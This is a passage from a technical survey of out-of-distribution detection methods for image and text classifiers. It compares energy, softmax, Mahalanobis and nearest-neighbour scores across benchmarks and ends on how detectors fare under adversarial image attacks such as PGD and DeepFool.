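Scaling discards the length of the feature vector, which can help with detection. The energy score can still use that length. Apart from the constants $b_c$, doubling $z$ doubles every logit, so longer vectors tend to produce a larger top logit and hence a lower energy.

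### Contrastive training

Training with cross-entropy only pushes the true class's logit above the others, which can leave the features of a class spread over a wide region. Supervised contrastive learning acts on the features directly, pulling together those of examples with the same label and pushing apart those of examples with different labels. The tighter clusters leave more empty space between them, and an OOD input that falls there has no close neighbours.

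On CIFAR-10, contrastive training lowered the average FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour distance from 29.15% to 11.07%, with improvements on all five sets of OOD images. It also lowered the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance, from 37.94% on an ordinary network to 16.52% with SSD+, a detector that uses Mahalanobis distance on contrastively trained features. That drop of about 21 percentage points is larger than the drop of about 9 from switching from Mahalanobis to nearest-neighbour distance on the ordinary network. Some of the improvement from contrastive training may come from training for longer, because the contrastive network trained for 500 passes over the data and the ordinary one for 100.

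A contrastive network usually has a small extra module, the projection head, that compresses the features before the contrastive loss is applied. Sun and colleagues got better results on every test set when they measured distances before this module rather than after it. They suggest that the compression loses information useful for detection.

### What the optimality theorem assumes

Sun and colleagues also prove a theorem under which thresholding $r_k$ is equivalent to the best possible decision rule, given an estimate of the density of familiar features. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs is OOD. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input with scaled features $u$ is familiar is

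$$p(\text{in} \mid u) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(u)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(u) + \varepsilon\,p_{\text{out}}(u)}$$

The neighbours provide an estimate of $p_{\text{in}}$. Of the $n$ stored vectors, $k$ lie within distance $r_k$ of the input. Dividing the share $k/n$ by the area of that patch of the sphere gives

$$\hat{p}_{\text{in}}(u) = \frac{k}{c\, n\, r_k^{\,m-1}}$$

where $m$ is the number of features and $c$ is a constant. On the circle, $m = 2$ and $c$ is about 2, so the estimated density is 3.2 at 8 degrees and 0.24 at 50 degrees.

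The remaining term, $p_{\text{out}}$, is not known in advance. The theorem assumes that OOD features are spread evenly over the parts of the sphere where familiar features are rare, and never occur elsewhere. Under this assumption, the probability that an input is familiar depends only on $\hat{p}_{\text{in}}$, which falls as $r_k$ grows, so setting a threshold on $r_k$ is equivalent to setting one on that probability.

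Like Bitterwolf and colleagues' result, the theorem uses uniform noise as the comparison, but among features instead of pixels. Networks often map an unfamiliar animal near a familiar one, and the theorem assumes this doesn't happen. It even assumes that the border of the OOD region lies at exactly the density where the decision changes.

The density estimate is also weak in high dimensions. The theorem relies on a known bound on the estimate's error, and one of the bound's two terms is $(k/n)^{1/(m-1)}$. The CIFAR-10 network has 512 features, so with 50 neighbours among 50,000 images this term is $0.001^{1/511}$, or about 0.99, compared with 1 if $k$ were equal to $n$. The theorem explains what the distance is meant to estimate, but experiments have to justify using it.

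### Memory and search time

The energy score needs no storage beyond the classifier. Mahalanobis distance needs the class averages and one covariance matrix. For an ImageNet network with 2,048 features, these take about 25 megabytes at four bytes per number. Nearest-neighbour distance needs the stored training vectors, and 1.2 million of them take nearly 10 gigabytes for the same network. For a BERT classifier with 768 features, 50,000 stored texts would take about 150 megabytes.

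Searching only a sample of the training set is faster, with almost no loss in detection performance. With 1% of the ImageNet training set and $k = 10$, average FPR95 was 54.32%, compared with 54.68% for the full set. Sun and colleagues used Faiss, a library for fast similarity search, and measured 10.31 milliseconds per image with the full set and 7.04 with the 1% sample. Softmax confidence also took 7.04 milliseconds, and Mahalanobis distance took 35.83.

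*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, is less optimistic. It lists nearest neighbours among the methods that can increase the computation needed for inference by orders of magnitude. Differences in implementation and in the size of the stored set probably explain much of the disagreement. The paper also warns that storing training features exposes the detector to privacy attacks, which matters if the training texts are confidential.

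### The best average on CIFAR-10 without a single win

Sun and colleagues compared the four scores on one CIFAR-10 network trained with ordinary cross-entropy. The figures are FPR95 in per cent.

| OOD images | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | Neighbours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SVHN, house numbers | 59.66 | 54.41 | 9.24 | 27.97 |
| LSUN, cropped scenes | 45.21 | 10.19 | 67.73 | 18.50 |
| iSUN, scenes | 54.57 | 27.52 | 6.02 | 24.68 |
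| Textures | 66.45 | 55.23 | 23.21 | 26.74 |
| Places365, scenes | 62.46 | 42.77 | 83.50 | 47.84 |
| Average | 57.67 | 38.02 | 37.94 | 29.15 |

Nearest-neighbour distance has the lowest average by almost 9 points, although it comes second on all five sets. Mahalanobis distance is better on SVHN, iSUN and Textures, and energy is better on LSUN and Places365. But each of those two scores does badly on at least one set, which raises its average. Mahalanobis distance, for instance, misses 83.50% of the Places365 images. Nearest-neighbour distance is therefore a sensible choice when the kind of OOD input is unknown, but a poor one when most of it is likely to be house numbers like those in SVHN.

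Results for a single score also vary between networks. Energy's FPR95 on SVHN was 35.59% in Liu and colleagues' test and 54.41% here, although both classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10.

### ImageNet and the weight of one test set

On an ordinary ImageNet network, nearest-neighbour distance again had the lowest average FPR95 of the four scores, at 54.68%, compared with 58.41% for energy, 66.95% for softmax confidence and 87.43% for Mahalanobis distance. However, energy had a higher AUROC than nearest-neighbour distance, at 86.17% against 84.37%.

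Nearest-neighbour distance leads in FPR95 only because of Textures, one of the four test sets. It missed 10.90% of the images there, while energy missed 53.72%. On the other three sets, which show plants and animals or scenes, it missed an average of 68.9%, more than energy (60.0%) and softmax confidence (66.6%), the baseline it is meant to replace.

The paper's main result is for contrastive training, where nearest-neighbour distance scored 38.47% and SSD+ scored 63.24%. This comparison is fair because both distances use the same features. The claim to beat the best competing method by 18 points is harder to interpret, because that method, ODIN, was run on the ordinary network. Sun and colleagues report no energy score for the contrastive network. Capping unusually high activations before measuring distances lowered the nearest-neighbour figure further, to 26.45%.

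### Nearby classes and distant images

OpenOOD v1.5 tests the scores under common rules. It is not fully independent of the nearest-neighbour method, since Sun and Li worked on both, but its results do not favour the method. The benchmark separates "near" OOD images, which are hard to tell from familiar ones, from "far" ones. For CIFAR-10, near images show other everyday objects, and far images show digits, textures or scenes. The benchmark leaves out the resized LSUN images that Liu and colleagues used, because visible artefacts make them too easy to detect.

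The table gives AUROC in per cent. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Relative Mahalanobis distance, a later variant, subtracts the distance to the average of all the training data, so it measures how much closer an input is to one class than to the data as a whole.

| Test | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Neighbours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.03 | 87.58 | 84.20 | 89.80 | 90.64 |
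| CIFAR-10, far | 90.73 | 91.21 | 89.72 | 92.20 | 92.96 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.34 | 82.50 | 61.93 | 82.57 | 81.57 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 90.13 | 90.86 | 74.72 | 88.06 | 93.16 |
| ImageNet, near | 76.02 | 75.89 | 55.44 | 76.99 | 71.10 |
| ImageNet, far | 85.23 | 89.47 | 74.25 | 86.38 | 90.18 |

Nearest-neighbour distance is the best of these five scores on far images in all three collections. On near images it is the best only for CIFAR-10, and on the full ImageNet it scores almost 5 points below softmax confidence. This may be because an image from a new class that resembles one of the 1,000 known classes has features close to that class's training features, while its softmax probability is still split between several similar classes. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, because Zhang and colleagues tuned $k$ on separate OOD validation images, while softmax confidence and energy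 needed no such tuning.

In a further test, they counted blurred, redrawn or newly collected pictures of the known classes as in-distribution. This lowered the near-OOD AUROC of softmax confidence on ImageNet from 76.02% to 60.79%, and most other methods lost more than 10 points. Such detectors evidently respond in large part to changes of style, like the background shift between film reviews and book reviews.

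### How the ranking changes with the classifier

The benchmark results above come from one kind of network per collection, trained in a standard way. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, January 2026) varied the training instead. It compared 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet with a different recipe, using eight sets of OOD images. SCALE, which adjusts the network's activations before computing an energy score, was the best detector on average. Its mean rank was only 5.15 out of 21, so other detectors often beat it. Softmax confidence was among the lower-ranked methods.

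Krumpl and colleagues also examined why softmax confidence falls behind. They split the familiar images into those that the classifier labelled correctly and those that it got wrong:

| AUROC, per cent | Softmax | Neighbours |
|---|---:|---:|
| OOD images against correctly classified images | 90.72 | 89.13 |
| OOD images against misclassified images | 67.70 | 83.96 |
| Misclassified against correctly classified images | 84.75 | 63.15 |

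Softmax confidence is slightly better when the classifier is right. It does worse overall because it flags familiar but difficult images as OOD. That is a fault if the goal is only to detect OOD inputs, but an operator who wants to withhold doubtful answers would also want to catch misclassified images, and softmax confidence is much better at that.

The interaction between detector and training recipe accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than the choice of detector alone. Recipes that raise accuracy through strong regularisation, such as blending pairs of training images, narrow the range of the largest logits and make familiar and OOD images overlap more. This most affects scores based on the classifier's output. Krumpl and colleagues therefore recommend distance-based or statistical methods, including nearest-neighbour distance and relative Mahalanobis distance, for networks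 with advanced training recipes. They consider the top detectors on existing benchmarks reliable for conventionally trained networks.

The architecture can reverse the ranking as well. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), from October, reports average AUROCs for three ImageNet networks, using a version of the nearest-neighbour score that it labels KNN*:

| Network | Softmax | Energy | Neighbours (KNN*) |
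|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ConvNeXt-B | 80.34 | 57.40 | 86.54 |
| MobileNetV3-L | 80.36 | 82.86 | 69.19 |
| ResNet-18 | 78.37 | 80.56 | 77.05 |

On ConvNeXt-B, energy is not far above chance, and nearest-neighbour distance performs much better. On MobileNetV3-L, nearest-neighbour distance is more than 13 points behind energy. Softmax confidence always ranks second of the three. Energy's poor result on ConvNeXt-B is consistent with the earlier finding that cross-entropy doesn't determine the overall level of the logits, but these figures don't establish the cause.

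Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, looked for a property of the network that predicts which detectors will do well. They measured how tightly each class's features cluster around the class average and how well those averages align with the output weights. Networks with similar geometry had similar rankings of detectors, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. Scores based on class averages or decision boundaries did better when the clusters were tight. For convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes were strongest on near OOD images, and scores that also use the geometry of the features caught up as the images became less familiar. OpenOOD found a similar near and far pattern, although the geometric scores that stood out in this study were relatives of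 the nearest-neighbour distance, such as NNGuide, which combines neighbours with the classifier's output.

### Mahalanobis distance after scaling

Sun and colleagues scaled the features before measuring nearest-neighbour distance, while Lee and colleagues' original Mahalanobis distance uses unscaled features. Scaling, rather than the use of neighbours, may therefore explain part of the gap between 87.43% and 54.68% on the ordinary ImageNet network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier likewise attribute much of Mahalanobis distance's poor performance on ImageNet to unscaled features.

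*Mahalanobis++* (2025) tested this by scaling the features to length 1 before computing the class averages and the covariance matrix. Across 44 ImageNet networks, the scaled version consistently had a lower FPR95 than the nearest-neighbour distance, and it was the best of all the methods tested on 30 of them. The same paper introduced the scaled version, so the result needs independent confirmation. But the comparison covers many more networks than Sun and colleagues tested, and it removes an advantage that the nearest-neighbour distance had.

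The evidence conflicts for vision transformers, which process images with the same attention mechanism that BERT uses for text. Sun and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour distance beat Mahalanobis distance on all four test sets with one such network. On one set of scenes, for example, its FPR95 was 48.40% against 80.51%. However, *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that Mahalanobis distance and its relative variant rank first in the OpenOOD results for vision transformers. The networks may have been pre-trained differently, which would change the geometry of their features. Anyone choosing between the two distances for a particular transformer would have to test both on it.

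## How well do these scores recognise text from another source?

Distances between feature vectors detect text that has little in common with a classifier's training data better than softmax confidence or energy does. Mahalanobis distance often detects such text better than nearest-neighbour distance, unlike in most of the image tests. When a text differs only in style, or only in belonging to a new class, the result depends mainly on whether the features are taken before or after fine-tuning.

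### How text differs from images

Many text classifiers have only two classes. For these classifiers, the energy score and softmax confidence can rank two inputs differently only if the inputs have different average logits. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify reviews as positive or negative and online comments as toxic or harmless. They tested each classifier on texts from a second source for the same task. In all four tests, energy and softmax confidence had FPR95 values within half a percentage point of each other.

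The average logit can also be misleading. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) trained ELECTRA, a model similar to BERT, to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. Its softmax confidence detected unrelated text with an AUROC of 78.17%, compared with 70.46% for its energy score.

IMDB reviews are also much longer than SST-2 reviews, averaging 230 tokens against 19, so a detector that only counted tokens could tell most of them apart.

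A third difference is that the encoder has processed a huge amount of varied text before the classifier is trained. An OOD text is unlike the classifier's training data, but it may closely resemble something from pre-training. Pre-training also lets a detector measure distances between features from either the pre-trained encoder or the fine-tuned one. Softmax confidence and energy need the output layer, so they are available only after training on the task.

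### Text unrelated to the training data

Jelenić and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and ELECTRA on eight datasets, including news, patents and product reviews. They used the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large and diverse corpus, as OOD text. Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than softmax confidence and energy in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. For RoBERTa, the average AUROC over the eight datasets was 78.5% for softmax confidence, 83.4% for energy and 92.5% for Mahalanobis distance. They did not test nearest-neighbour distance.

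The advantage of energy scores over softmax confidence came mostly from datasets with many classes. Jelenić and colleagues reduced three of these datasets to two classes and repeated the test. The table gives AUROC in per cent for RoBERTa.

| Training data | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patents, all classes | 70.15 | 85.84 | 97.35 |
| Patents, two classes | 89.74 | 88.23 | 97.66 |
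| Amazon reviews, all classes | 89.06 | 92.39 | 98.35 |
| Amazon reviews, two classes | 93.33 | 94.27 | 99.02 |
| Film genres, all classes | 75.02 | 86.45 | 95.12 |
| Film genres, two classes | 78.13 | 85.44 | 97.48 |

Softmax confidence is also low for familiar but ambiguous texts, such as a patent that fits several categories. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that there are fewer such texts with two classes, so low confidence is a better sign of OOD text. On the film genres, however, energy still leads softmax confidence by 7 points even with two classes.

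Mahalanobis distance needs the training texts, which people who download a finished classifier often don't have. Jelenić and colleagues therefore propose BLOOD, which needs only the model's weights. It measures how strongly small changes in a text's representation at one layer affect the next layer, and this sensitivity tends to be higher for OOD text. When measured between the last pair of layers, it gave an average AUROC of 80.6% for RoBERTa and 87.0% for ELECTRA, but Mahalanobis distance beat BLOOD in 15 of the 16 combinations.

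Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) found similar results in a larger comparison, *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) at several stages of fine-tuning and with several random seeds. Average AUROC was 89.7% for softmax confidence, 89.9% for energy and 93.8% for Mahalanobis distance. Each score's results had a standard deviation of 9 to 10 points, so the difference between softmax confidence and energy is negligible.

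For RoBERTa alone, Mahalanobis distance and energy both had an AUROC of 91.7%, and softmax confidence had 91.4%. However, with the threshold set to catch 95% of OOD texts, Mahalanobis distance had a false-alarm rate of 21.6%, compared with about 39% for the other two.

Colombo and colleagues also introduced TRUSTED, which averages a text's features over all layers and measures how central the average is among training texts of the predicted class. It projects the features onto many random directions and checks whether, in each direction, the text falls near the middle or an edge of the training texts. TRUSTED reached an AUROC of 97.0%. The same averaging lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance to 81.2%, perhaps because averaged features are further from the Gaussian distribution that Mahalanobis distance assumes.

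Two studies compare Mahalanobis distance with nearest neighbours on the same fine-tuned classifiers. Chen and colleagues trained on film reviews and posts from online discussion groups, and tested on OOD texts from quite different tasks. Average FPR95 was 32.29% for Mahalanobis distance, 43.58% for nearest neighbours, 52.31% for energy and 59.98% for softmax confidence. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) trained on the same discussion posts (the 20 Newsgroups collection) and tested on seven sets of OOD text. Mahalanobis distance did better than nearest neighbours on all seven, with an average FPR95 of 19.2% against 28.1%.

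This reverses the usual order for images. One possible reason is that fine-tuned features vary very little in most directions, and only Mahalanobis distance gives deviations in those directions extra weight. Neither study tested this explanation.

### New classes and new styles

Chen and colleagues also tested shifts of style and topic separately. For style, they used their four pairs of sources with the same task, such as SST-2 and IMDB. For topic, they used two datasets of news and two of requests to a digital assistant, withholding some classes of each dataset during training and using them as OOD text. The table gives averages over five random seeds, in per cent.

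| Score | Style, AUROC | Style, FPR95 | New classes, AUROC | New classes, FPR95 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax | 65.47 | 88.94 | 77.78 | 56.89 |
| Energy | 64.90 | 89.05 | 78.61 | 54.20 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned features | 72.25 | 80.95 | 88.54 | 33.89 |
| Neighbours, fine-tuned features | 72.58 | 80.99 | 89.47 | 32.84 |
| Mahalanobis, original features | 93.29 | 29.90 | 74.22 | 70.68 |
| Neighbours, original features | 92.66 | 28.67 | 78.72 | 63.92 |

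Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances on fine-tuned features are the best choice for detecting new classes, but both detect a change of style far better on the original features. The choice of features matters much more here than the choice between the two distances. Softmax confidence and energy barely detect a change of style, with an FPR95 not far below the 95% of random scores.

The error rates behind these averages varied widely between datasets. On ROSTD, a set of assistant requests, nearest-neighbour distance on fine-tuned features missed 0.71% of inputs from new classes, while energy missed 52.53%. On CLINC, another set of assistant requests, the two were close, at 13.50% for nearest-neighbour distance and 15.76% for energy. New classes of AG-News stories were hard for every score, and even nearest-neighbour distance missed 60.64%.

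Output scores can do worse than chance when the new style makes the task easier. Jelenić and colleagues trained classifiers on the very short SST-2 reviews and used Yelp reviews as OOD text. For ELECTRA, the AUROC was 42.96% for softmax confidence, 38.68% for energy and 39.31% for Mahalanobis distance on fine-tuned features. The Yelp reviews are longer and contain more clues to the writer's opinion, and the classifiers labelled them more accurately than the SST-2 reviews, as in Arora and colleagues' experiment. High confidence on the Yelp reviews was therefore justified, but it made them look more familiar than the training data.

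### What fine-tuning does to distances

Uppaal and colleagues compared RoBERTa's original features with fine-tuned ones in more detail. They tried three kinds of fine-tuning, and the figures here are for ordinary cross-entropy. The table gives FPR95 in per cent.

| Training data and OOD text | Neighbours, fine-tuned | Neighbours, original | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis, original |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
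| Discussion posts, then inference exercises (RTE) | 41.0 | 0.0 | 28.5 | 0.0 |
| IMDB reviews, then SST-2 reviews | 74.1 | 21.0 | 61.8 | 0.4 |
| News stories, then new news categories | 46.5 | 84.5 | 46.7 | 93.9 |

Pre-training places texts of the same kind close together, so all the discussion posts form one cluster and the RTE texts another. Fine-tuning splits the cluster of posts into one cluster per class. An OOD text that was far away then tends to fall between the class clusters, closer to the training data. New categories of news, by contrast, start inside the same cluster as the familiar news, and only fine-tuning pulls the familiar classes away from them.

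In the news test, Uppaal and colleagues report the same figures, to three decimal places, for cross-entropy and contrastive fine-tuning, which suggests a copying error. The reversal is better supported, because Chen and colleagues also found it on average across their four datasets with new classes.

Chen and colleagues looked for information that RoBERTa loses during fine-tuning on SST-2. At several points in the training, they trained small classifiers to predict, from RoBERTa's features, a text's length or whether two of its words had been swapped. Accuracy on sentiment rose, while accuracy on these two properties fell, along with the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews. This is a correlation, but it makes sense that a model trained only on sentiment would lose information about length.

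The near-perfect results for the original features may therefore also partly reflect length. In the style tests of Chen and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance on these features missed at most 1.54% of OOD texts for the two pairs of film reviews, which differ enormously in length, but 44.40% and 73.65% for the two pairs of online comments. In the tests with discussion posts, Uppaal and colleagues found an FPR95 of 0% for six of the seven OOD sets. The exception was IMDB, whose texts are also long.

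The results also depend on the set-up. With IMDB as training data, nearest-neighbour distance on RoBERTa's original features missed 21.0% of SST-2 reviews in one study and 1.48% in the other. The original features' advantage in detecting differences in style was also smaller with other encoders. With BERT and the larger version of RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR95 of about 60% on original features and about 84% on fine-tuned features.

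Training the output layer alone before training the whole network preserves some of the information that fine-tuning loses. With this method, Chen and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance missed 60.26% of texts in a new style, down from 80.95%, but 41.59% of texts from new classes, up from 33.89%. Uppaal and colleagues suggest stopping fine-tuning early, because detection of text from other sources gets worse as training continues.

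Another option is to use both sets of features. Chen and colleagues' GNOME score computes a Mahalanobis distance in each, puts the two on a common scale and averages them:

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{M_{\text{pre}}(x) - m_{\text{pre}}}{s_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{M_{\text{ft}}(x) - m_{\text{ft}}}{s_{\text{ft}}}\right)$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each distance over familiar validation texts. Suppose a text is 4 standard deviations above the mean on the original features and exactly average on the fine-tuned ones. Its score is 2, so the unusual style still raises the score. GNOME's FPR95 was about 37% for style and 36% for new classes. It was slightly worse than the better set of features in each case, but it had no severe weakness in either. GNOME also has to run every text through the original encoder, which adds a second pass.

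### One token or an average

Most of the results above use the vector at the classification marker. Chen and colleagues also tried averaging over all the tokens in the last layer of the original RoBERTa. For Mahalanobis distance, this lowered the FPR95 for new classes from 70.68% to 56.41% but raised it for style from 29.90% to 36.14%. Including the first layer in the average lowered the FPR95 for new classes further, to 47.54%, and left it at about 36% for style. The average probably contains more information about the text's words, which helps to identify a new topic.

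Averaging token vectors can also hide an anomaly completely. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each text has two tokens and each token has two features. A familiar text has the token vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an OOD text has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both average to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can distinguish them.

Their method, AP-OOD, learns several directions $w_j$ and computes a separate weighted average for each. Tokens that point in the direction $w_j$ get more weight:

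$$\bar z_j = \sum_s a_{js} z_s, \qquad a_{js} = \frac{e^{\beta\, w_j^\top z_s}}{\sum_t e^{\beta\, w_j^\top z_t}}, \qquad d^2 = \sum_j \left(w_j^\top \bar z_j - w_j^\top \mu_j\right)^2$$

The vector $\mu_j$ is the same kind of weighted average over the whole training corpus, and $\beta$ controls how uneven the weights are. With $\beta = 0$ all tokens count equally, and with as many directions as features the formula becomes the Mahalanobis distance. In the example, with $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$, $w^\top \bar z$ is 1.93 for the familiar text and 0 for the OOD one, so the two are no longer identical.

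Hofmann and colleagues tested OOD detection on PEGASUS, a model fine-tuned to summarise BBC news, using other news, Reddit posts and chat dialogues as OOD text. FPR95 computed from the encoder's features averaged 60.56% for nearest neighbours, 39.69% for Mahalanobis distance and 4.67% for AP-OOD. The gap was widest for articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, which resemble BBC news most closely. Nearest neighbours missed 99.39% of these articles, Mahalanobis distance 92.16% and AP-OOD 12.88%.

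The ranking of the two older distances reversed with the features PEGASUS uses to generate its summary, where nearest neighbours had a slightly lower average FPR95 (38.98% against 41.51%). All the methods did poorly on a model that translates English into French. With the encoder's features, both older distances missed about 80% of OOD texts and AP-OOD missed 75.25%. These models generate text and have no class logits, so the experiments don't measure how well energy scores work on text.

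### Are the scores answering the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a better formula can't fix such failures. Softmax confidence and energy indicate how sure a classifier is about which of its known labels to assign, and feature distances indicate whether an input's features are unlike those of the training data, but neither measures whether the input came from the training distribution. A classifier trained only to separate cats from dogs need not learn features that distinguish either from an aeroplane.

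In one test, a network learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then received pictures of dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the network had learned nothing that distinguishes dogs from cats. Output scores, including softmax confidence and energy, also performed poorly, with an average FPR95 of over 60% across 14 ImageNet models.

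Their language example uses BART, a language model trained on Multi-NLI to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The uncertainty-based scores had an FPR95 above 95% on SNLI and above 92% on QNLI, two other collections of sentence pairs. Random scores would have done just as well on SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so BART may have good reason to be confident about it. QNLI is stronger evidence for the objection because the QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, which requires different labels.

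Li and colleagues also tried to measure how much error is unavoidable for any feature-based detector. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images, although OOD images would not be available when training a real detector, and treated its remaining errors as irreducible. Even with a very large pre-trained vision model, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5% short of perfect on a difficult test set. "Irreducible" is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss differences that a curved boundary or a nearest-neighbour distance would pick up.

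In a second, more persuasive experiment, selecting the most useful directions in feature space for each OOD set raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one OOD set made detection worse on others, so nobody can tell which directions to keep without knowing what the OOD inputs will look like.

A perfect model of the training data can detect OOD inputs less well than a poor one, because the best score depends on where the OOD inputs lie. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring inputs by their exact density under the first curve gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving the modelled curve far to the left makes it fit the familiar data badly but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because larger values now always count as more suspicious. The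 optimality theorem for nearest neighbours avoids this difficulty only by assuming how OOD features are distributed.

The results on text support much of this objection. Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa's original features missed none of the RTE texts but 93.9% of the texts from new news categories, so it can work very well or be useless depending on what changes. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that results on particular datasets may not show a general ability to detect OOD text. However, Hendrycks and Gimpel claimed only a tendency, and for clearly unrelated text that tendency is strong enough to be useful, with average AUROCs of 90% or more for Mahalanobis distance.

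Li and colleagues think the most natural remedy is to add a class for "anything else", but this works only if the outliers used in training resemble those that appear later. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters and mice.

Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should flag text that differs only in style. Chen and colleagues defend flagging it in safety-critical uses because accuracy tends to drop significantly on such text. Li and colleagues would often prefer a classifier that handles the change, and they found that training with outliers can make classifiers worse at this. In their test, Outlier Exposure reduced accuracy on altered images of the known classes by more than 10%.

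## What happens when the inputs are adversarial images?

Researchers have tested energy and nearest-neighbour scores on adversarial images, which have small, deliberate changes to their pixels. The results depend mostly on the attack. The scores detect some images from attacks that stop once the predicted label changes. But when an attack continues until the model assigns high confidence to a wrong label, softmax confidence and energy can rank the altered images as more familiar than clean ones.

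### Two threats

An attacker can target the classifier or the detector. To fool the classifier, the attacker alters an in-distribution image, such as a photograph of a cat, so that it gets the label "dog". To fool the detector, the attacker can alter an OOD image, such as a house number sent to a CIFAR-10 classifier, so that the detector accepts it as in-distribution. The attacker can also alter in-distribution images so that the detector rejects them, which would overwhelm an operator with false alarms.

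Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) complain in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* that work on OOD detection uses "robustness" ambiguously for both threats. A detector can do well against one and badly against the other, so the tests below fall into two groups.

Most attacks limit how much they change the image so that a person still sees the same picture. A common limit lets each pixel value change by at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a value on the scale from 0 to 255 can change by up to 8.

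### Sixteen detectors and four attacks

Lorenz and colleagues attacked the classifier only. They altered the test images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and measured how well 16 detectors separated the altered images from clean ones. The attacks had full access to the classifier but took no account of the detector:

- FGSM takes one step, changing every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the classifier's loss.
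- PGD takes many smaller steps of the same kind and keeps the total change within $\varepsilon$.
- Masked PGD changes only a randomly placed patch but has no limit on the size of the change, so the patch is visible.
- DeepFool searches for the smallest change that carries the image across the decision boundary.

PGD and DeepFool succeeded on almost every image, but FGSM changed the label of only 59% of the CIFAR-10 images. The table gives AUROC in per cent for a ResNet-18 on the two CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

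| Images and attack | Softmax | Energy | Neighbours | Mahalanobis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 86.85 | 84.71 | 85.84 | 79.60 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 81.14 | 81.04 | 82.08 | 79.22 |
| CIFAR-10, masked PGD | 74.68 | 73.80 | 75.02 | 69.86 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 43.62 | 39.61 | 69.18 | 84.48 |
| CIFAR-100, DeepFool | 65.92 | 65.44 | 63.06 | 52.53 |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM | 85.08 | 88.14 | 84.69 | 51.31 |
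| CIFAR-100, masked PGD | 66.23 | 66.61 | 64.03 | 50.63 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 27.04 | 24.49 | 43.07 | 84.18 |
| ImageNet, DeepFool | 60.76 | 63.79 | 58.09 | 49.18 |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 70.45 | 74.42 | 68.43 | 52.93 |
| ImageNet, masked PGD | 22.21 | 10.64 | 48.40 | 89.98 |
| ImageNet, PGD | 4.08 | 0.12 | 55.74 | 99.95 |

The study also covers ImageNet-200 and a vision transformer, Swin-T, but it gives identical figures for the two, which is probably a copying error.

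Energy and nearest-neighbour distance detect DeepFool images on CIFAR-10 no better than softmax confidence does. At thresholds that accepted 95% of clean images, nearest-neighbour distance accepted 38.78% of the attacked images and energy accepted 51.23%. All three scores did worse on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with AUROCs between 58% and 66%. This is probably because the classifiers for those datasets label only about three quarters of clean images correctly, compared with 95% for CIFAR-10. Many clean images would then lie close to a decision boundary, so attacked images stand out less.

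The scores differ much more in performance under PGD. Energy's AUROC of 0.12% on ImageNet means that an attacked photograph had a higher energy than a clean one in about 1 pair in 800. Nearest-neighbour distance did not reverse the ranking, but its AUROC of 55.74% was barely better than chance.

### Why DeepFool and PGD have opposite effects

DeepFool stops near the decision boundary, where the two leading logits are almost equal. Softmax confidence is low there, and the top logit has often fallen, which raises the energy. PGD keeps increasing the cross-entropy loss after the label has changed. With $T = 1$, that loss can be written in terms of the energy:

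$$L = -\ell_y - E(x)$$

PGD can therefore increase the loss by lowering the true class's logit, the energy, or both. Lower energy makes an image look more in-distribution under the energy score.

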